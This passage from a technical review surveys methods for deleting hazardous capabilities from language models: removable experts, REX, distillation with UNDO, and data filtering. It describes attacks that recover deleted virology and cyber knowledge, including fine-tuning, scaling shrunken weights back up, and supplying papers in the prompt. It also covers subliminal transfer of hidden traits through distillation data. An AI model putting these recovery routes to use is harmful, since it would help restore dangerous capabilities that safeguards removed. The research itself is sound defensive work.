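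Sundara Rajan and colleagues compared most directly a removable part planned from the start with one added afterwards. They replaced the attention layers of the generator trained on all of ImageNet with the three-branch version, then trained it again on the same data. With the unsafe branch detached, the classifier recognised no restricted classes in pictures from either this retrofitted model or the one that had the branches from the start. But when prompts asked for those classes, the retrofitted model's pictures covered 54% of the variety in real pictures of them, compared with 22% for the other model. The researchers suspect that the new attention layers relearned some of the restricted knowledge to fit the older layers around them.

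The evidence for language models is less direct. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU, which doesn't zero anything, so nobody has run the Wikipedia test on a model that was trained normally before its biology neurons were found and zeroed. Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned concepts return quickly, as they did in Lo and colleagues' experiments, because it is hard to find exactly the right part of a trained network. *LACUNA* supports this explanation, since a crude method durably erased its planted facts when it targeted the right weights.

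The developer must name the capability before pretraining, so this approach can't be applied to existing models unless their knowledge can be moved into a removable part, as a method called REX attempts. The weights that remain after removal also retain some of the forbidden knowledge. They learn it from forget data that the labels missed, from GRAM's occasional updates to the core, and from permitted text that overlaps with the forbidden subject. Because of that overlap, even a perfectly separated model could do no better than a filtered one.

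An attacker might also be able to infer something about the missing part from the surviving weights. Zhang and colleagues filled the gaps left by ConceptPrune using the correlations between a missing weight and its neighbours. That attack would not work directly on SGTM, which removes whole neurons and attention heads. A missing weight still has neighbours in surviving neurons, but all the other weights of its own neuron are gone too, so an attacker can't tell how that neuron related to the surviving ones. GRAM may leave no visible gap, since its core is normally as wide as an ordinary model's feed-forward layer.

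The removable part and the rest of the network trained together, however, so the rest may have adjusted to the removable part's output. In SGTM, the dedicated part was on while the rest of the network learned from unlabelled text. In GRAM's main experiment, a module was on for a fifth of the general batches. Any adjustments could contain clues about what the missing part did, although probably more about its effect on general text than about the virology it held. No published experiment appears to have tried to reconstruct a missing part from the rest of the network; Shilov et al. and Roland et al. tested only fine-tuning. A reconstruction would be easy to score, because the developer still has the original part for comparison.

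## Moving existing knowledge into removable experts

A developer who decides to delete a capability usually has a finished model already, which is too late for SGTM or GRAM. The developer then has to add a removable part to the model and get the model to use it. This is easiest in a mixture-of-experts model, because its feed-forward layers already consist of separate pieces.

### How mixture-of-experts models work

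In these models, each feed-forward layer is a collection of smaller networks called experts. A router, which is a table of weights, scores every expert for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the token "virus". Only the first two experts run. Their shares are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27, so the layer produces:

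output = 0.73 × E₁(x) + 0.27 × E₂(x)

The other two experts don't process this token, and a training step on it leaves their weights unchanged. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with about 35 billion weights, has 40 layers. Each layer has 256 experts, eight of which are used for any given token, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

To remove an expert, a developer deletes its weights and its row in the router. Deleting virology would be easy if a few experts held all of a model's virology, but researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. Some think it is subjects such as biology, and others think it is surface patterns such as grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that their specialities are narrower than a subject, and gives the example of an expert for patent and legal citations. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a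 small group of experts handled most of the processing in every subject tested, while less-used experts handled the knowledge specific to each subject.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron inside the experts contributed on different kinds of text, such as medicine, code and mathematics. They then picked out the neurons that ranked in the top 6.25% for only one kind. In Qwen3.5, about 14% of the experts, or roughly 35 in every layer, held 83% of these exclusive neurons for a given kind of text. Experts typically serve several subjects, so removing all of these experts to delete medical knowledge would damage other subjects. It would also miss many of the neurons that medicine relies on, because across the six models studied, only 28 to 40% of the top neurons for one kind of text were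 exclusive to it.

### Unlearning inside an expert

A developer can also unlearn knowledge inside experts instead of removing them. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first tried ordinary unlearning methods on mixture-of-experts models and found that they did unusual damage. On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 41.9% to 26.1%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.8% to 35.6%.

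Changes in routing caused much of this damage. As unlearning progressed, the routers began sending hazardous tokens to different experts. The experts that held the knowledge dropped out of use with their weights largely intact, and unlearning damaged the experts that replaced them. Freezing the routers didn't prevent this, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next layer's router.

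SEUF finds the expert in the model with the largest average share of the forget data, and changes only that expert and its router. An extra penalty keeps the router sending the forget data there. This changes 0.06% of the model's weights. When Zhuang and colleagues combined SEUF with RMU, WMDP accuracy fell to 25.4% and MMLU accuracy stayed at 53.5%. In a separate test on 400 questions, an automated search for prompts did not recover the forgotten answers.

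One expert is unlikely to hold everything, though. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) overrode the router in unlearned models to send hazardous questions to the experts the original model had used. Some of the forgotten answers returned, even after unlearning with SEUF. Fewer returned with their own method, GRIP, which keeps sending retain data to its original experts and lets unlearning change all the experts.

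Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning one expert preserved more general ability than unlearning three or six at the same level of forgetting. However, that comparison favours small edits and doesn't show what the other experts still know.

*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that hazardous text activates several experts. Its method, TRACE, unlearns in every expert that is unusually active on the forget data. Retain data helps preserve an expert's general ability only when retain tokens reach that expert, so one that processes 30% of the hazardous tokens and 3% of the retain tokens is trained heavily to forget and only lightly to retain. TRACE corrects this by giving more weight to the retain tokens that do reach it. At a similar level of forgetting on WMDP, TRACE preserved 9% more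 general ability than the best competing method.

SEUF, GRIP and TRACE all leave every expert in the released model, where an attacker can fine-tune it.

### Moving a fault into new neurons

The alternative is to add a new part, get the unwanted behaviour to settle there, and delete it. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, did this with small image classifiers that had trained on corrupted pictures. In one test, the corrupted pictures carried a mark and a false label, so the classifier had learned to put any picture with that mark in the same class. The developer has found only some of the corrupted pictures, and the rest are still in the training data. REM works as follows:

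1. Add new neurons with random weights.
2. Use NPO to make the original neurons forget the known corrupted pictures.
3. Train on all the data again to repair the damage. Every picture passes through all the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, except that the known corrupted pictures all share one selection. NPO continues on the original neurons.
4. Delete the new neurons.

Repairing the damage would normally bring the fault back, because the model would relearn it from the undiscovered pictures. The shared selection lets the fault form outside the original neurons instead. When the developer knew about half of the marked pictures, the share that the original neurons put in the false class fell from 99% to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

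Averaged over several kinds of corruption, classifiers treated with REM correctly labeled 81% of the corrupted pictures and 91% of clean ones, compared with 65% and 88% for NPO alone. Most of that improvement didn't depend on the new neurons, since a version of REM that never redirected anything to them still reached 77% and 90%.

In REM, NPO suppresses the fault in the old neurons, and the new neurons learn it from the data rather than from the old ones. The scores measure only how the classifier behaves after the new neurons are removed, so the old neurons may still hold enough information about the fault to make relearning fast.

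### How REX uses copied experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge in large language models into removable experts. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), their method from Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds these experts from copies of existing ones, so they hold relevant knowledge from the start.

To choose which experts to copy, REX counts how often the router selects each one on hazardous text and on general text, then takes the eight in each layer with the largest difference. An expert that processes 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones is probably doing general work. An expert that processes 12% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones is a better choice, even though it handles less hazardous text, because the difference is 11 points rather than two.

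REX then goes through these steps:

1. Copy the chosen experts and their rows in the router. Scale down the originals, by half in the case of biology on Qwen3.5, so that they compete less with the copies.
2. Train on a mixture of hazardous and general text. As in SGTM, a mask stops hazardous text from changing the original experts. General text can neither use the copies nor change them. Both kinds of text update the router, and everything outside the experts and routers stays frozen.
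3. During this training, penalise the router if it sends too little hazardous text or too much general text to the copies.
4. Excise the copies.
5. Apply a light round of RMU to the experts that remain in three early layers.

The training uses two routing penalties. For biology on Qwen3.5, one applies when the copies' share of the routing weight falls below 75% on hazardous text or rises above 2% on general text. The other applies when a copy comes close to ranking among the top eight experts for a general token. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, the training raised the copies' share on hazardous biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%.

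"Relocation" is a slightly misleading term for the Qwen3.5 biology experiment, because the copies had already inherited the hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero, so they kept that knowledge, and hazardous text changed only the router, which learned to send such text to them. The originals were at half strength and learned only from general text, which was supposed to make their hazardous knowledge fade.

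### What excision removed

The next table shows the results for biology on Qwen3.5, as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Version of the model | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After training, with the copies in place | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| After excision alone | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| After excision and RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| After RMU alone, on the original model | 41.6 | 81.8 |

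Excision alone removed about 20 of the original model's 58 points above guessing, so most of the measured knowledge stayed in the other weights. Adding RMU brought the score close to guessing, but RMU alone produced most of that drop.

Jin and colleagues also put the copies back after the RMU step, which raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that the copies store the hazardous knowledge. But that knowledge can't be only in the copies, because the model scored 62.9% without them before RMU. RMU changed experts in three of the 40 layers, and the copies let hazardous text bypass those experts. Much of the knowledge may therefore have stayed in the other weights throughout, with RMU blocking the model's access to it. Putting the copies back in only those three layers would help show which explanation is right.

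Jin and colleagues ran a control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, to test whether it matters which experts the developer removes. The model scored 79.4% on WMDP biosecurity with the copies in place and 64.3% after they were removed. When the researchers kept the copies and removed eight random original experts from each layer instead, the score averaged 78.9% over five attempts. MMLU accuracy was about 82% either way.

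So the drop doesn't come just from making the model smaller. But the control doesn't show how much the training contributed, because random experts may have little to do with biology. A harder comparison would take the original model and remove the experts that REX selects for copying, without further training. Jin and colleagues don't report that experiment.

They tested parts of the training separately on Intern-S2. With only SGTM's masking rule for hazardous text, the score after excision was 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method. Keeping general text away from the copies raised the score slightly without the routing penalties (to 70.2%) and lowered it slightly with them. These differences are small compared with the 39 points above guessing that remained even with the full method.

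The loss in neighbouring subjects was again much larger than the drop in the MMLU average. After excision and RMU, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% on all the others. Excision appears to cause most of this loss, because Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the same ten subjects after RMU alone and 68.2% after excision and RMU.

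Jin and colleagues see the loss as a sign that excision removes knowledge, whereas RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions. They may be right, but a developer who uses REX to remove hazardous virology also has to give up a good deal of ordinary medicine.

### Fine-tuning before and after excision

Developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions before releasing it, and users often fine-tune it again. Jin and colleagues tested REX with 250 million tokens of instruction data, after removing the life-science material. They report that Qwen3.5's WMDP biosecurity score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a separately tuned RMU baseline rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

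The 42.8% figure depends on the order of the steps. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back, fine-tuned the full model, and then removed them again. Someone who has only the released weights can't do this, because the developer keeps the hazardous experts.

When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the excised model on the same harmless data without putting the experts back, its score rose to 63.0%. This test is closer to what an outsider could do. The table gives WMDP biosecurity scores for all three models before and after fine-tuning, separated by an arrow. The second column shows the score after excision with neither RMU nor fine-tuning.

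| Model | Excision alone | RMU alone, then fine-tuned | Excised model, fine-tuned as it is | Full model fine-tuned, then excised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 62.9 | 41.6 → 78.8 | 32.4 → 63.0 | 32.4 → 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 64.3 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 29.6 → 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 70.2 | 48.5 → 71.5 | 33.6 → 55.7 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, harmless fine-tuning cancelled the effect of RMU, returning the excised model's score almost exactly to its level after excision alone. The same fine-tuning raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than one point, so the models had not simply become better at multiple-choice tests, and the knowledge must have been in the excised model's weights.

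The effect of excision lasted better. After fine-tuning, the excised Qwen3.5 scored about 16 points below the version treated with RMU alone, and the gap was similar for the other two models. Some of the benefit of RMU also remained in Gemma 4, and in all three models for cybersecurity. For example, in Qwen3.5 treated with both excision and RMU, fine-tuning raised the cybersecurity score from 28.2% to 35.9%, still below the 43.2% measured after excision alone.

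Jin and colleagues attribute the benefit of fine-tuning the full model to its routing. Text related to the hazardous subject goes to the copies, so whatever the model learns from that text is removed with them. Absorption may also contribute, since the copies leave little error for fine-tuning to correct by reversing RMU's changes to the weights. Without the copies, fine-tuning has to reverse those changes to improve the model's answers.

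A developer who uses REX should therefore finish all training before the final excision. That does not protect the model once other people can fine-tune it. The released Qwen3.5 would start at 42.8%, and Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune that version further. The rise to 63.0% is the closest available evidence of what fine-tuning would do, and it probably understates the risk, because an attacker who wanted virology knowledge would train on virology.

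No experiment, even in the appendices, involved fine-tuning an excised model on hazardous text. There was also no reference model, so we don't know how much of a head start the excised model would give an attacker. The held-out-facts test would be a good next step.

REX may also leave a structural trace. In each layer of the excised Qwen3.5, eight of the 256 experts are the originals that REX scaled down by half, and later training changed them at a low learning rate. Counting experts would not reveal this, because the original model also has 256 per layer. But an attacker could look for experts with unusually small weights, scale them back up and see whether the model got better at biology. Nobody appears to have tried this.

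## Copying the permitted behaviour into a fresh network

Like every edit to a finished network, REX leaves most of the old weights in the released model. A developer can instead train a new network to produce the same outputs as the old one, then discard all the old weights. This is called distillation, and the old network is called the teacher and the new one the student.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to move what a large network had learned into a smaller one. In ordinary training, the target is the correct answer. In distillation, the target is the whole list of probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible answers. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

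loss = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. If the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.18. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

These probabilities carry much more information than the correct answer alone. On a test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match a larger network, which made 67.

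Copying can leave out a suppressed capability because the student's target comes from the teacher rather than the text. Suppose a developer has suppressed a teacher's Korean, so that after any Korean sentence it gives every token about the same probability. A student can then train on Korean text without learning Korean, because its target is this same flat distribution whichever word comes next.

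Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, turned this into a way of deleting capabilities. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. Ordinary unlearning stops a model from showing a capability but leaves much of it in the weights.
2. Distillation copies what the model shows and none of its weights.
3. A student that starts from random weights should therefore acquire the permitted behaviour without the suppressed capability.

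### The same behaviour from two starting points

Lee and colleagues first tested whether the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, with Korean as the forget data. They also trained a reference model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the reference model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

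Both students came to behave almost exactly like the reference model. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean over 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster than the student that started from random weights and the reference model, which both relearned it at about the same speed.

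The result was the same in models with 300 million weights that had learned arithmetic and were meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

The best an unlearning method can do on outputs is match a reference model perfectly, and this experiment came close. Both students had the same teacher and ended with nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must come from the weights they started with. If Yoon, Jun and No's definition of unlearning compared only outputs, the student that started from the bilingual weights would satisfy it while still retaining a good deal of Korean.

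### Distilling an unlearned teacher

A developer who already had a reference model could release it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it as the teacher with the full model after ordinary unlearning, which takes less compute to produce. They tried MaxEnt, RMU, and gradient ascent combined with training on retain data. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using the original training text. This step needed no labels to separate English from Korean.

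MaxEnt took only 100 steps to suppress Korean. It raised the teacher's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance to relearning depends on how well the teacher separates what to keep from what to forget.

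*DUET* (2026) also found that the results of distillation depend on the teacher. Distilling from a model that had gone through aggressive gradient ascent produced poor forgetting and badly damaged the student's general knowledge. Copying only that model's outputs on forget data worked better, but not as well as copying a teacher whose prompt made it withhold the knowledge.

English and Korean are also unusually easy to separate because they use different alphabets. A teacher can give flat predictions on Korean with little effect on its English. A teacher that suppressed virology as thoroughly would probably have to give worse predictions on ordinary medicine too, because the subjects overlap.

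### Damaging the weights instead of discarding them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The more damage the developer does, the longer the repair takes and the less of the old structure should survive. The damaged weights are:

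new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

Here α sets how much of the old model to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. With both at 1, the student starts from scratch. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1, an old weight is 0.5 and its random counterpart is −0.3, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.182. Lee and colleagues used these values of α and β for their main comparison. At these settings, most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights and little from the noise. They found that α affected resistance much more than β did.

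The developer then distils the unlearned model into its damaged copy. Lee and colleagues stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on retain data, or after one pass through the pretraining data. They scored resistance to relearning on a scale where the unlearned model is 0 and the reference model is 1. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the amount of training, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to help much.

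With α at 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. After 500 steps of relearning, these models kept a better balance between retained and forgotten skills than models protected by SAM or RepNoise. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80% of the compute needed to train that model.

That saving may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues measured computing in training steps, but each step of distillation also runs the teacher. A training step takes roughly three times as much computing as running the model once, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to each step. If each step covers the same amount of text, 60 to 80% of the steps takes about 80 to 107% of the computing. Training also stops when the student reaches 95% of its teacher's performance, and the teacher is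 already somewhat worse than the original model. A reference model trained only to that level might need fewer steps too.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove the biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, but Lee and colleagues were able to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many, which was too few to repair heavy damage. The table shows the model's accuracy on MMLU after the repair.

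| α | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 for Gemma because at 0.6, which had worked well on the smaller models, Gemma could only guess. They attacked the models with seven combinations of training data, text length and small changes to the weights, each at several learning rates. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning in every case. But UNDO was not clearly better than SAM or RepNoise once they accounted for the lost general knowledge.

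They also set β to zero in this test, so the only damage was multiplying every weight by 0.75. Shrinking the weights doesn't destroy information, because anyone could divide them by 0.75 and get the unlearned model back. Any lasting protection has to come from the distillation that follows, which was very short here. An attacker might benefit from scaling the weights back up before fine-tuning. None of the seven attacks did this, although some shrank the weights a little further.

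A fuller repair seems feasible for a model of this size. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the model in the Korean experiment, it would have to train on about 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as Lee and colleagues used. Their longest runs took around seven hours on one H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. At that speed, the repair would take about a week on 100 of these chips. Nobody appears to have published such a run, or a test of UNDO on a larger model.

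### What a new network cannot inherit

A student trained from fresh random weights copies no weights from the original model. It therefore has no zeros or random filler for an attacker to find, and no rows or columns that correlate with missing weights. Subtracting the original model's weights from the student's would not reveal an edit, because the two networks arrange their learned information differently, as Kodama and colleagues found in their two-layer networks. UNDO offers less certainty, since any α below 1 keeps part of every old weight.

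The student inherits the teacher's behaviour, including any odd behaviour that unlearning produced. A model that gives flat predictions after every Korean sentence is easy to recognise, since a model that had never read Korean would probably make more ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to detect unlearning from written answers, and these might therefore also work on a distilled student, though the researchers did not test one.

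### What the teacher's outputs can carry

Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student network can learn from a teacher's output probabilities. They removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data, then trained it to match a teacher that could recognise all ten digits. After they raised one bias that was much too low, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 on pictures of other digits.

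They raised these small probabilities by dividing the network's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If a teacher gives three digits scores of 10, 4 and 0, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.998, 0.002 and 0.00005. At a temperature of 20, which Hinton and colleagues used in another digit experiment, they are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, so the student can easily learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

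A developer can't delete a capability just by leaving the forget data out of distillation, because the teacher's predictions on other data can still convey it. Suppose a chemistry text says that a compound can be made from A, and the teacher can also describe a dangerous route from B. When the teacher predicts the next word after "can be made from", it may give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.35. A student trained to match those probabilities would learn about B as well as A, even though the text mentions only A. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports a related effect, in which a student gained a teacher's knowledge of a domain even though the distillation data contained no examples of it.

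In both experiments the teacher could use its knowledge. Lee and colleagues suppress the knowledge first, so their method depends on whether traces of it remain in the teacher's outputs. Research on subliminal learning suggests that such traces can be very hard to see. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training.

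Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data, the angle between the two steps in weight space is at most 90 degrees. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher was learning.

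They then demonstrated the effect with a capability instead of a preference. They gave a digit classifier, the teacher, extra meaningless outputs and trained a student to match only those outputs on random images. The student learned to recognise digits well, but only if its starting weights were the same as the teacher's or had been matched to them in behaviour.

A developer who wants to delete a capability should therefore give the student new random weights instead of reusing the original model's starting weights. The theorem also suggests caution about UNDO, whose student starts as a copy of its teacher with the weights scaled down. Imitation might pull the student back towards the old weights, including those that carry the suppressed capability. Lee and colleagues did not test for this.

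Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer between models with different origins, but later researchers have found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with many pairs of small language models. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded every control's, and the typical increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

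| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. Researchers told a Qwen model to love cats and had it generate a million number lists. After training on those lists, another copy of the Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. Text may carry such signals better than numbers, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that ordinary prose could pass a hidden bias between model families, even after paraphrasing.

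Starting from new weights therefore weakens this kind of transfer but does not stop it. New weights may not weaken the transfer much in the form of distillation that Lee and colleagues use. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its written numbers, preferences passed between models with different starting weights, and students that shared a base model with the teacher had no consistent advantage.

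However, much of that signal was visible in the teacher's probabilities, which were often unusually high for animal names even though the training text contained none. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. This supports Lee and colleagues' reasoning, provided that none of the teacher's probabilities reveal the capability on any of the text used for distillation. A teacher that avoids choosing the dangerous answer could still reveal it by giving it the second-highest probability.

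Developers may also be able to limit transfer during distillation. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) found that hidden preferences build up as the student's weights drift in a particular direction. Restraining that drift reduced the share of malicious responses that a student picked up from its teacher from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on its main task.

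None of this shows that a student could learn virology from a teacher that had unlearned it. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, which would be much harder to convey through faint differences in probability than a single preference, such as a favourite animal. Lee and colleagues' students relearned Korean slowly, which suggests that little of it had passed to them. Lee and colleagues did not run the held-out-facts test on a distilled student, which would be a good way to find out whether individual hazardous facts are passed on.

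### Whether to distil or retrain

UNDO saves at most a modest amount of computing compared with training a reference model on filtered data and releasing that. The stronger argument for distillation is that it needs far fewer labels. Filtering requires a decision about every document in the pretraining data, while Lee and colleagues labelled only about 0.01% of it to unlearn Korean or multiplication.

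One could object that a developer with those few labels could use them to train a classifier, label the rest of the data with it, and filter automatically. An unlearned teacher works in much the same way, since it has to recognise hazardous text to give flat predictions on it. If it fails to recognise a passage, the student learns what the passage contains from the teacher's normal predictions, just as it would learn from a passage that a filter missed.

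Still, using an unlearned teacher has two practical advantages over filtering the training data. The developer can measure what the teacher still reveals, and repeat the unlearning if necessary, before the expensive step of training a new network. With filtering, the developer learns what the new model can do only after training it. A teacher can also change its predictions for a single word, whereas a filter that removes whole documents also discards any useful text in them.

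The comparison is most favourable when a company already plans to distil a model. Developers often do this to make a smaller model that costs less to run, and Google used distillation for some of its Gemma models. The student would start from new weights anyway, so the main extra compute is for the unlearning itself, which took 100 steps for Korean and ten for arithmetic. The teacher may also lose some general ability during unlearning.

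## What no deletion can guarantee

Even after a perfect deletion, a network can learn. If a student network learned no virology from its teacher, someone with its weights could still train it on virology papers. Developers can find out how much work that takes by training a model on data with a subject filtered out and then trying to teach it that subject.

### Teaching a model what it never learned

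In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving text about hazardous biology out of the data for some of them. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by dropping any that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

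They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers from WMDP. The models resisted relearning hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected by editing after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

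The whole attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which O'Brien and colleagues accept is not much. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. A different attack may also need far fewer steps, as Rosati and colleagues' 126-step attack on a Deep Ignorance model suggests. They used a learning rate of 0.00003 rather than O'Brien and colleagues' 0.00002, but the experiments may have differed in other ways too.

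Filtering can be more precise than this. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases but kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model also needed 13 times as much medical text as a model edited with RMU. However, larger models needed less text to catch up, as a share of pretraining, even when their training data had been filtered.

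Relearning a subject can be harder than learning it is for a model that never trained on it. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with training against the subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures are in millions of tokens.

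| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, DETER raised the amount of text needed to recover the deleted capability about twentyfold. Every model still recovered it, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's training data. DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

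These numbers are not directly comparable to the much larger 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance attack, because Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss, which a model can probably lower long before it can answer expert questions. The results also do not show that DETER's models knew less medicine than the filtered ones, since slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is absent.

### Information supplied in the prompt

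Someone may be able to restore a missing capability without training the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions.

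O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact stated in an abstract. It is less convincing for a collection of technical papers that a novice could not understand without help, because a capable model can still read after virology is deleted from its weights, and it could explain the papers and combine what they contain.

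### Working out what is missing

A model may also be able to reconstruct deleted knowledge from what it still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) represents each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". Suppose a developer deletes that fact but the model keeps two others:

- Wyatt Ross's full sister is Ana Ross.
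- Ana Ross's mother is Camila Flores.

Full siblings have the same mother, so the deleted fact follows. The developer also has to delete at least one of the two supporting facts. In general, deep unlearning requires that nobody can deduce the target from the retained facts, however many steps of reasoning they use.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as working backwards from a conclusion to the premises that support it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) provides a benchmark with six types of logical inference, including chains that pass through intermediate facts.

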